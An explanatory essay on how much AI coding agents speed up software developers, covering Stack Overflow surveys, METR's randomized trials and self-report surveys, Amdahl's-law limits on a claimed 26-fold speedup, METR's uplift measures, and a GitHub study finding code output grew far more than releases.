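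Hand-coding can survive as a hobby, and one 23-year-old who commented on Lawson's essay intends to keep it as one. Another reader valued meeting another programmer through the work, which a hobbyist coding alone would miss. An agent might now build a copy of Pinafore, Lawson's program for using Mastodon, the reader wrote, "but I would never have met you." The reader had once contributed two small changes to Pinafore and remembered Lawson reviewing the work, fixing it and giving credit in the release notes.

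None of this shows how many programmers feel the loss. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 33% of respondents were unhappy at work and 22% were happy, a worse result than the year before. But unhappiness at work has many causes, and only about 22% of those who gave an opinion of AI tools viewed them unfavourably.

### How developers say they work

Two smaller surveys from Stack Overflow suggest that supervised use was normal in early 2026. In late April, 1,100 developers and other working professionals answered questions about agents. According to Stack Overflow, 63% "rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot", and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. The share using agents at work had risen from 31% in 2025 to 59%.

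The 63% is hard to interpret because Stack Overflow doesn't give the question's wording or say whether people who don't use agents had to answer it. If only users answered, nearly two-thirds of them rarely or never let an agent run alone. If everyone answered, and the 41% who don't use agents all chose "never", then only about 37% of users rarely or never let an agent run alone. The survey also can't show whether people are slipping in the way Lemmer-Webber predicts, since it measured autonomy only once. Worry was falling, though, as the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents dropped from 57% to 47% in a year.

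The February survey, which Stack Overflow designed with OpenAI, was about learning, not finished code. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 64% of almost 900 Stack Overflow users used AI to learn, up from 44% in 2025. Asked what kept them from using AI to learn, 38% chose a lack of trust in the results. Only 1% used AI as their sole source, while 58% combined it with technical documentation. Stack Overflow has an interest in this finding because it runs one of the sites where people check AI answers. Using other sources to learn also doesn't mean that people read every line an agent writes.

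Stack Overflow's larger October survey found the same caution. In it, 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, but nearly all of them attached conditions, most often that the output be easy to check. Most developers' stated attitude is therefore close to supervised use, though they may act differently when work piles up.

### Four questions of fact

Whether programming is worth doing by hand, and whether a community ought to understand its software, are questions that no measurement will settle. The disagreements that evidence could narrow are these:

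1. How much faster do developers work with agents, once they count the time spent describing tasks, checking results and correcting mistakes? If Lemmer-Webber is right, careful review uses up much of the gain.
2. Does more code lead to more finished software? Dix expects a flood of useful programs, while LLVM's maintainers worry about changes that cost more to review than they are worth.
3. Does code that agents write, and that people read only in part, hold up as well as hand-written code when someone has to change it months or years later?
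4. Will employers need fewer programmers, and will beginners still learn enough to supervise agents? LLVM keeps AI away from its "good first issue" tasks because newcomers learn the code by doing them.

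## How well developers judge their own speed

To say how much time AI saved on a task, a developer has to guess how long it would have taken without AI, because nobody can redo a finished task without already knowing the answer. The Bluesky developer's year was a guess of this kind. METR has been trying since early 2025 to replace such guesses with measurements. Its studies show that developers can be badly wrong about how AI affects their speed, and that checking their estimates gets harder as the tools improve.

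### The 2025 trial

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025, with models that are now long out of date (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers already contributed regularly to these projects.

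Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, then estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they couldn't use any AI, including autocomplete. The developers submitted their work for review as usual, made the changes reviewers wanted and reported their total time.

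The team chose at random which tasks got AI, so the two sets should have been about equally hard. It also settled the list of tasks before assigning them. Several earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise with AI even if no more work gets done. A fixed list avoids this problem because a bug counts as the same task however much code the fix contains.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range that allows for chance) from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On these averages, a task that took 71 minutes with AI would have taken an hour without it, but the developer would have guessed almost an hour and a half.

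Economists and machine learning experts were no more accurate than the developers, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively. The developers' forecasts correlated moderately well with the actual times, at about 0.6 both with AI and without it. They could generally tell longer tasks from shorter ones, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time.

### Why the trial used familiar, mature projects

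Earlier experiments had found large gains on small, artificial tasks. In one, developers built a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the models' training data. Other research had suggested that less experienced workers gain the most from AI, and few studies had looked at experts.

METR therefore chose people who knew their projects very well. On average, they had worked on those projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

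These conditions make it hard for an AI tool to help. There is only moderate evidence that the slowdown was larger on tasks developers had done before. The developers also knew things that nobody had written down. One explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, but the model didn't have that information. By contrast, a developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

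Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the changes away and doing it by hand.

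Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code, which is close to the supervision LLVM asks for. The trial therefore somewhat supports Lemmer-Webber's argument that careful review uses up the time an agent saves. But reviewing and cleaning up the output took only about 9% of their working time when they could use AI. That is about six minutes of the 71-minute task, which is not enough to explain the 11 extra minutes.

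Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, but the trial couldn't establish whether this was why they felt faster.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down by about as much as the rest, which weakens the most obvious objection, that the developers didn't know the tools well enough. By chance, the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% slowdown already corrects for this; the uncorrected difference was 34%.

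The trial included only 16 developers, so its estimate of how much AI slowed them down is imprecise. The finding that they misjudged their own speed is firmer. Even if AI added only 2% to the time they took, the low end of the confidence interval, they were wrong to think it had saved them a fifth of their time.

### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after more open-source developers had started using agents. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial's 57 developers worked on 143 projects and submitted more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the 47 newcomers came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

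The table gives the results of both trials. The last column shows each average as a speedup, which is the time without AI divided by the time with it, so a value below 1x means slower with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | As a speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 who returned | -18% | -38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 newcomers | -4% | -15% to +9% | 1.04x |

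A negative figure here means that tasks took less time. METR's phrase "speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated code, describes the returning developers' result as "essentially unchanged" from the original slowdown, apparently because the reviewers took -18% to mean slower.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticises posts that treat the same number as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The interval for each group in the second trial runs from a clear gain to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

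The returning developers' interval barely overlaps with the one from the first trial, which suggests that AI was helping them more than before. The newcomers' gain was smaller, even though more of them worked on the small, new projects where the first trial gave reason to expect AI to do better. But the two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance.

### Why METR doesn't trust the follow-up

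METR considers the follow-up only very weak evidence of how much more AI was helping. The main problem is selection effects. As with the Bluesky replies, the people who took part probably differed from those who didn't, and the tasks included probably differed from those left out. There was a hint of this after the first trial, when one participant said they would probably not join another because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

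By late 2025 this had become common. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to give up AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Most of these problems would make AI look less helpful than it was:

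| Problem | Effect on the measured gain from AI |
|---|---|
| Developers who expected most from AI declined to take part | Probably too small |
| Participants held back tasks that they wanted AI for | Probably too small |
| Lower pay put off people who disliked working without AI | Probably too small |
| Some participants didn't finish tasks they had to do by hand | Too small if they dropped the longest ones |
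| Participants did other work while an agent ran | Too small if they logged the wait, too large if they left out time spent directing the agent |
| Quality, tests and documentation differed with and without AI | Could go either way |

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but does nothing for the other six. With AI, all ten take eight hours, a saving of 20%. If the developer leaves two of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining eight tasks take seven hours with AI, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%. If the developer leaves out all four, the measured saving is zero.

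METR thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, and that the result is likely a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers. This assumes that people who expect more from AI also gain more from it. The first trial is a reason for caution, because its participants expected AI to speed them up and it slowed them down. Still, someone who expects AI to save 18 hours out of 20 would have to be very wrong for it not to help.

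Running several agents at once makes it hard to measure the time each task takes, and better recruitment wouldn't solve that. If a developer has one agent fixing a bug while another writes tests for a different feature, an hour of the developer's attention is split between the two tasks. Some participants said they found it hard to log their time when they worked this way. Counting the full hour for both tasks would make AI look slower than it was.

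METR concluded from its conversations with participants that AI tools were probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right, especially as the models had improved a great deal, but the trial doesn't reliably measure the size of the gain.

### Estimating the missing time from transcripts

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Amy Deng of METR tested this in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, published in February 2026. The study used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January.

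One AI model condensed the longer transcripts. Another then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results. Deng told it to count failed and abandoned work as zero and to leave out time spent setting up the agents. To measure the time with AI, Deng added up the ten-minute periods in which a person had typed at least one message, counting each period once even if the person was directing several agents.

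Time savings, calculated as the time without AI divided by the time with it, were about 1.5x for one person and up to about 13x for another. The person with the largest saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, and nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. Running several agents may therefore save a lot of time, though the study can't show that it caused the difference.

Deng calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the true gain, for several reasons. People mostly use Claude Code for work they expect it to do well, so the transcripts leave out tasks where it wouldn't help. Staff may also use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. And they usually work in areas they know, where they would be quicker by hand than the general engineer whose time the model estimated.

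Time spent on work other than coding also lowers the figure. In Deng's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with a 4x time saving and four hours in meetings with none. The coding would have taken 16 hours without AI, so the researcher does 20 hours of work in eight, a gain of 2.5x. The bound is "soft" because someone who got even more help from AI with other work could exceed it, although Deng doubts this applied to METR's staff.

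The model's estimates need checking too. Deng compared them with 34 estimates by staff and found that the model's were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and mostly longer. But the staff were also guessing how long the work would have taken by hand, so the comparison shows that the model's estimates resemble people's, not that either are accurate.

The method could also miss some supervision time. If someone spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing, that time doesn't count. But a single short message counts as a full ten minutes, so the method could overcount time as well as undercount it.

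Several staff also estimated their own speedup at the end of a day's work, and all their estimates were lower than the transcript figures. Deng already had good reason to think the transcript figures were too high, so the gap doesn't mean that developers had started to underestimate AI. As METR employees, these staff also knew better than most how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

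### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed a larger group about how AI affected their productivity. It published the results in May as *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. In its summary, METR notes "reasons to be skeptical of the magnitude" of the reported impact. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. Half regularly used Claude Code.

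The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording. METR expected the value figures to be lower because people can use AI to quickly finish things that don't matter much.

METR's survey asked about value in three ways. The first question asked how many months the respondent would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI. The second asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI. METR designed the first and third questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. People seem to have a general sense that AI helps them a lot, and to turn it into a number only when asked.

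The sample is also a weak basis for conclusions about other workers. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. METR removed ten respondents whose answers were badly inconsistent, but that check wouldn't detect people who were consistently wrong.

Respondents also looked back at March 2025, when the first trial was under way. Their median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable at the time. This is close to the speedup the trial's participants had expected, but the trial measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people doing different work, so the trial's result doesn't prove the respondents wrong. But a year later, they evidently still believed that AI was already helping them in early 2025.

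METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing about the first trial made their estimates more realistic. It also thinks the staff may have overcorrected, or that AI may be less useful for the kind of work they do.

METR then looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of another two because what they described didn't match its sense of what agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It didn't have enough information to judge the other two.

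So METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of them. The check was informal and relied partly on intuition. It also covered only the most extreme answers, where one would expect the biggest mistakes, so it doesn't show that the median answer was equally inflated.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Nobody had to pay, and METR treats the answers as weak evidence. At most, they suggest that respondents believed in their gains. The developers in the first trial presumably did too, since they kept choosing to use AI on tasks where it slowed them down.

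### Comparing two models instead

METR's latest attempt avoids asking anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, METR, 30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which everyone did the same task with one of two Anthropic models. Each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script as much as possible. A fine-tuning script is a program that gives an existing AI model further training.

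People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

This design solves some of the follow-up's problems. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, because METR set the task. Nobody risked having to do it by hand, so people who depended on AI had less reason to decline to take part. Since participants were competing on how fast the script ran, METR could compare their results without asking them to guess how long the job would otherwise have taken.

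The 1.8x figure doesn't measure how either model compares with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 halved their speed, they would still be slightly slower with Fable 5 than without AI. The second case seems very unlikely, but the pilot can't rule it out.

It is also just one task, and an unusually easy one to score, because participants and agents can run the script and see whether it got faster. This gives an agent a clear target, as the tests did in the Bun rewrite. The newer model's gain could be smaller on a feature whose users haven't decided what they want. Even so, a large difference between two models released in the same year is a good reason not to use the 2025 slowdown as an estimate for current tools.

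### What a developer's estimate is worth

When METR published its survey, it knew of only one study that had compared developers' estimates with a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure. That was its own trial of 16 developers in early 2025. No comparable check exists for people using today's agents, so nobody knows whether they overestimate their speed as much as those 16 did.

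The error in that trial is still a useful guide to which claims deserve caution. The developers believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. A developer who reports a gain of 20% or 30% could easily not have sped up at all. Someone who reports a threefold speedup would have to be wrong by a factor of more than three to have slowed down. If the error were the same as in 2025, the true speedup would be about 2x.

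That correction is only an illustration. The error could be larger now, because developers running several agents may find it harder to keep track of time. It could also be smaller, because a drop from days to hours is easier to notice than a saving of a few minutes. A sincere report of a threefold speedup is still decent evidence that AI made that work faster, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much faster.

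Asking more people wouldn't fix this, because the developers in the trial tended to err in the same direction, as did the experts. It wouldn't fix the bias in the Bluesky replies either.

Developers are more reliable when they describe what happened, such as how long they spent, what they asked the agent to do, whether the result passed its tests and how much of the code they read. A developer who wants a better estimate of the time saved could copy METR's method by listing tasks, flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one and recording the hours. Many would not want to do half the tasks by hand, as METR found. That reluctance shows how much they value the tools, but they may value them for making work easier, even when they don't make it faster.

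## What a feature built in two weeks instead of a year implies

The Bluesky developer's claim that his feature took two weeks instead of a year implies a 26-fold speedup, whatever the feature was. But AI rarely speeds up every part of a job, and the parts it doesn't help with limit the total gain.

### How much work AI can leave untouched

Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967 for computers with many processors. Suppose AI makes a share s of the original work k times faster and does nothing for the rest. The rest still takes 1 − s of the original time, and the accelerated part now takes s/k, so:

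overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI did its share instantly, s/k would be zero and the speedup would be 1/(1 − s). For the speedup to reach 26, the share AI didn't speed up, 1 − s, could be at most 1/26, or about 3.8% of the original year. That is two weeks, the length of the whole job, and the work AI didn't speed up had to fit within it.

The limit is tighter in practice, because running and directing agents also takes time. If AI did its share 50 times faster, 51 weeks of the original work would take about one week, leaving only one week, or 1.9% of the year, for everything else.

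*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same formula to AI in hardware design. If generating a design is 20% of the work, a tool that does it 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by only 1.235 times. The 20% is an illustration, and agents may also speed up specification, debugging and checking, which would increase the share of the work that gets faster.

Typing code is a fairly small part of most developers' jobs. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024, who spent about 11% of their week coding and 12% on meetings and other communication. If AI had reduced the coding time to zero and changed nothing else, they would have worked only 1.12 times as fast. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers estimated that writing code took 29% of their week, debugging 14% and running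 tests 10%. Making all three instant would slightly more than double their speed. Meetings took another 17%, so even if everything except meetings were instant, these developers would work less than six times as fast.

A developer whose working week otherwise stayed the same could not come close to a 26-fold speedup. But these figures are averages across everything developers do, and a single feature can differ greatly from them. Someone building a feature alone may have no meetings about it, and if AI lets one person do the work of a team, the team's meetings disappear too.

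The share of work AI didn't help with also depends on whether it is measured against the original year or the two weeks. A developer who spent one of the two weeks on design and review could truthfully say that AI didn't help with half of his time. That week would still be less than 2% of the year, so spending much of the two weeks on review doesn't disprove the claimed speedup.

### Work that could meet the condition

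The best candidates are jobs like the Bun rewrite, with settled requirements and automatic checks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the work that remains for people: explaining what they want, dividing up the job, checking the results and correcting mistakes. In the model, the amount of this work depends on how many decisions are "novel", meaning the agent can't predict what the person wants, and on how much of the checking is automatic.

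Liang's example settings give a rough idea of how hard it is to reach a 26-fold speedup. If explaining a decision takes as long as making it by hand, and the agent's work takes no time, the speedup could reach 26 with fully automatic checks as long as fewer than about 9% of decisions were novel. With no automatic checks, it could not exceed about 14, even if no decisions were novel. Liang chose the settings rather than measuring them, so the exact limits mean little, but automatic checks clearly make a large difference.

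Andreas Kling, founder of the Ladybird browser, had a job that fitted these conditions well. In early 2026 he used agents to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. He required the new code to produce exactly the same output as the old, and more than 65,000 tests showed no regressions. He decided what to translate and how the Rust should look, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, says the work took about two weeks and would have taken him "multiple months" by hand. If he meant three to six months, the work went 6.5 to 13 times faster.

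So with tools from the same winter as the Bluesky claim, even a job this well suited to agents may have fallen well short of a 26-fold speedup. The Bun rewrite, which used a newer model, did better. Its creator estimated that the work would have taken three engineers a year, and it was merged after 11 days, which is about 33 times faster in calendar time.

Both projects replaced existing code with equivalent code, but a feature normally adds something new. A new feature could still qualify if, for example, it followed a published standard that came with its own tests, or added a file format to a program that already handled nine. A feature that changes how customers use a product is a worse candidate, because people have to decide what they want and may change their minds when they see it.

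### How an inflated year gives the same figure

A developer would also arrive at 26 if the job would really have taken five months and he guessed a year.

*MirrorCode*, from the research group Epoch AI, tests models on large coding tasks by having them rebuild existing programs without seeing the code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost all of gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that makes the model 6 to 49 times as fast. The whole range comes from uncertainty about the engineer's time.

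Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each pull request to OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken by hand. On the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the Bluesky developer's estimate of a year was too high by the same factor, his speedup was about tenfold.

| True time without AI | Speedup if it took two weeks with AI | Most that AI can have left untouched |
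|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 26x | 3.8% |
| 26 weeks | 13x | 7.7% |
| 13 weeks | 6.5x | 15% |
| 6 weeks | 3x | 33% |

Even a careful, honest person can overestimate the year, for example by comparing calendar time with working time. Someone who would have worked on a feature for five hours a week, in the evenings, would have spent 260 hours on it in a year. Two full-time weeks with an agent are 80 hours, so the work would be 3.25 times as fast, even though the calendar time fell from a year to two weeks.

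The year may also include work that the two weeks didn't. In January, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, said that Claude Code had produced in an hour a system matching what her team had been building for a year. Taken literally, that is a speedup of about 2,000 times. According to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour...* (2026), she then explained that the team had built several versions during the year without finding a clear winner, and that an agent starting from the best surviving ideas could make a decent "toy version" in an hour. The agent didn't have to repeat the team's work of finding out which ideas were good.

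Finally, the developer might have built something smaller by hand. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) notes that scientists who got a more powerful computer usually ran a more detailed calculation in about the same time, rather than the same calculation faster. Developers with agents may likewise add options and polish they would otherwise have left out. The feature might then take a year to reproduce by hand, even though nobody would have built that version without agents.

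### METR's three measures

METR addressed this problem in May 2026 by separating three kinds of "uplift", its word for the gain in productivity from AI. METR defines them as follows:

- **Uplift on old tasks** starts with the work a person would do if AI weren't available. It is the time this work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same calculation for the work the person chooses once AI is available.
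- **Uplift in value** is how much more valuable the person's work becomes with AI, when they can choose different tasks with and without it.

Under certain assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the proof and its assumptions. The assumptions are that the person has a fixed amount of time and chooses the most valuable mix of tasks, and that value grows in proportion, so doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

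To see why the order holds, suppose AI lets someone do their old tasks twice as fast. They can then do twice as many and produce twice the value, or more if they switch to better tasks, so the gain in value is at least twofold. Now suppose their new mix of tasks would take three times as long without AI. Before AI, they could have done a third of that mix and produced a third of its value. They chose something else, which must have been worth at least as much, so the gain in value is at most threefold.

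People don't always choose tasks so well. They choose based on how much they think AI helps, which developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged. They may also choose a task as a way to learn a new tool. METR accepts that these complications could reverse the order in practice.

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, four on documents and four on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day equally, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

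The old tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. METR supposes that value equals the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. With that formula, value rises from 4 to about 5.66, or 41%.

### A coding task that falls from 26 hours to one

The same method works for a speedup like the Bluesky developer's. Suppose a coding task takes 26 hours without AI and one hour with it, a document takes an hour either way, and a developer splits 52 hours equally between coding and documents. The developer finishes one coding task and 26 documents without AI, or 26 of each with it.

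With AI, the old tasks would take 27 hours instead of 52, an uplift of about 1.9x. Without AI, the new tasks would take 702 hours instead of 52 (26 for the documents and 676 for the coding), so the uplift is 13.5x. By the square root rule, value rises from about 5.1 to 26, an uplift of 5.1x.

| Time for one coding task | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
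| 1 hour to 30 minutes | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 5 hours to 1 hour | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 26 hours to 1 hour | 1.93x | 5.1x | 13.5x |

When AI halves the time a task takes, it doesn't matter much which measure people use, but when the work goes 26 times faster, as with two weeks instead of a year, the highest figure is seven times the lowest. A developer could honestly report either.

The 5.1x depends heavily on the square root rule, which assumes that extra coding tasks remain fairly useful. If each coding task were useful only with 26 documents, the other 25 tasks would be worthless without more documents. The developer would therefore spend some of the saved time writing them, and the gain would be just 1.9x. If coding tasks could completely replace documents, the developer would stop writing documents and gain the full 26x. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows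 that, in general, the gain in output for someone who uses their time well lies between the result of Amdahl's formula (here 1.9x) and the speedup on the accelerated tasks (here 26x).

### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick. Such a task adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. Cunningham compares AI to a price cut that brings a Cadillac, a luxury car, down to the price of a Toyota, while other cars stay the same price. A Toyota driver who switches gains less than the full difference between the two old prices, because they were never willing to pay that difference.

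*Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors started making personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each might once have taken him months, but Cunningham and Whitfill don't think his productivity rose enormously, because he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests he didn't value them much. Kwa gives similar examples from METR's work, including building a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check.

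Work that people wouldn't have done without AI may be common. When METR checked its estimates from Claude Code transcripts, one staff member reported on eight pull requests. This person wouldn't have done about three and a half of them without AI, and those made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. The sample is tiny, but in a survey inside Anthropic, respondents said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work.

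The Bluesky developer chose to spend two weeks on his feature, so he presumably thought it was worth at least two weeks of his ordinary work. If he would not have spent a year on it, then by the same logic it was worth less than a year of that work. The gain could therefore be anywhere from nothing to almost 26-fold, and the time saved doesn't narrow that range.

Some work that took too long to justify before AI can still be very valuable. METR accepts that measuring speed can miss cases where AI makes more valuable tasks possible. A feature worth 11 months of work isn't worth building if it takes 12, but is well worth building if it takes two weeks. The team would not have done the Bun rewrite by hand either, but it fixed bugs, so it is hard to dismiss as unnecessary.

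METR's proof also has a gap because it assumes that people could have done a fraction of the new work before AI and got the same fraction of the value, which often isn't possible. A small company with only enough money for three months of development gets nothing from a quarter of a year-long feature. If the feature is what keeps the company in business, cutting the time to two weeks could be worth far more than even the uplift on new tasks suggests. The feature's value depends on who needs it, and can't be worked out from the two development times alone.

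### One feature and a developer's year

Suppose the claim is exactly right, and the developer spends the other 50 weeks of his year on work that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, all of that work would take 102 weeks instead of 52. His uplift on new tasks for the year is therefore just under 2x, even though he built one feature 26 times as fast. To average 26x for the year, he would have to build 26 such features and do nothing else.

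He also can't assume AI would do as well on other features, because people give agents the jobs they expect agents to do well. METR makes a similar criticism of a study by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), which took time savings from conversations with Claude and applied them to whole categories of work. The savings may be real for the requests people chose to make, but much smaller for the rest of the category.

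The two-week feature may be genuine, but it is weak evidence of how much more he gets done in a year, even if he has a steady supply of suitable features. If such features took up a tenth of his time both before and after AI, and AI made them 26 times faster to build, his uplift would be about 1.1x on old tasks and 3.5x on new ones. If value is calculated as in METR's example, but with these features given a weight of one-tenth, it would rise by about 1.4x.

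## Whether more code becomes more finished software

To measure how much more developers get done in a year, it is better to count what they finish than to add up the time they save on separate tasks. Two large studies from 2026 did this, one for people who work on public GitHub projects and the other for companies. In both, the amount of code grew a lot after people adopted AI tools, but finished software grew much less.

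### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted an AI coding tool. Microsoft gave them records of who used GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. They identified users of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from the marks these agents leave in public projects.

The researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had been about as active on the same date one year earlier. They avoided comparisons within the same year because people who seem not to use AI may use it privately, and those who really don't may be less active anyway. They measured how much each person's weekly output had changed from their earlier average. They estimated the tool's effect as the difference between the two developers' changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the burst of activity that comes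 with trying a new tool had passed.

With autocomplete alone, commits rose by about 40%. Adding agents that a developer supervises brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and releases rose by 30%. The table shows the separate effects behind these rounded totals, as of May 2026.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
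|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

The totals add the effect of autocomplete on people who adopted it in 2022 to the effects of agents on people who adopted them in 2025, so no single developer went through all of these changes. The total for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which can't make releases themselves.

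People often adopt a tool when they start a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, came with a 23% rise, some of which may be a real benefit. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the 109% rise with supervised agents.

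The percentages exaggerate how much total output grew, because they give each developer's gain equal weight. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output grows only 11%. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter gained 62%.

The release figures are the least reliable. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had made at least one release in the 11 weeks before adoption, about 12% of those who adopted agents. The figures therefore exclude anyone who finished and released a first program thanks to AI. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, but the gains for Codex and GitHub's supervised agent were close to zero.

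According to the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the paper by Demirer and colleagues, Musolff is a paid research consultant for Microsoft. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has little to gain from the finding that most of the extra code doesn't lead to extra releases.

### More new apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at software released on four marketplaces. In Apple's App Store, new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, although that growth began before agents were common. On Google Play, new apps had long been declining when they reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and they have since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software,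 showed no acceleration.

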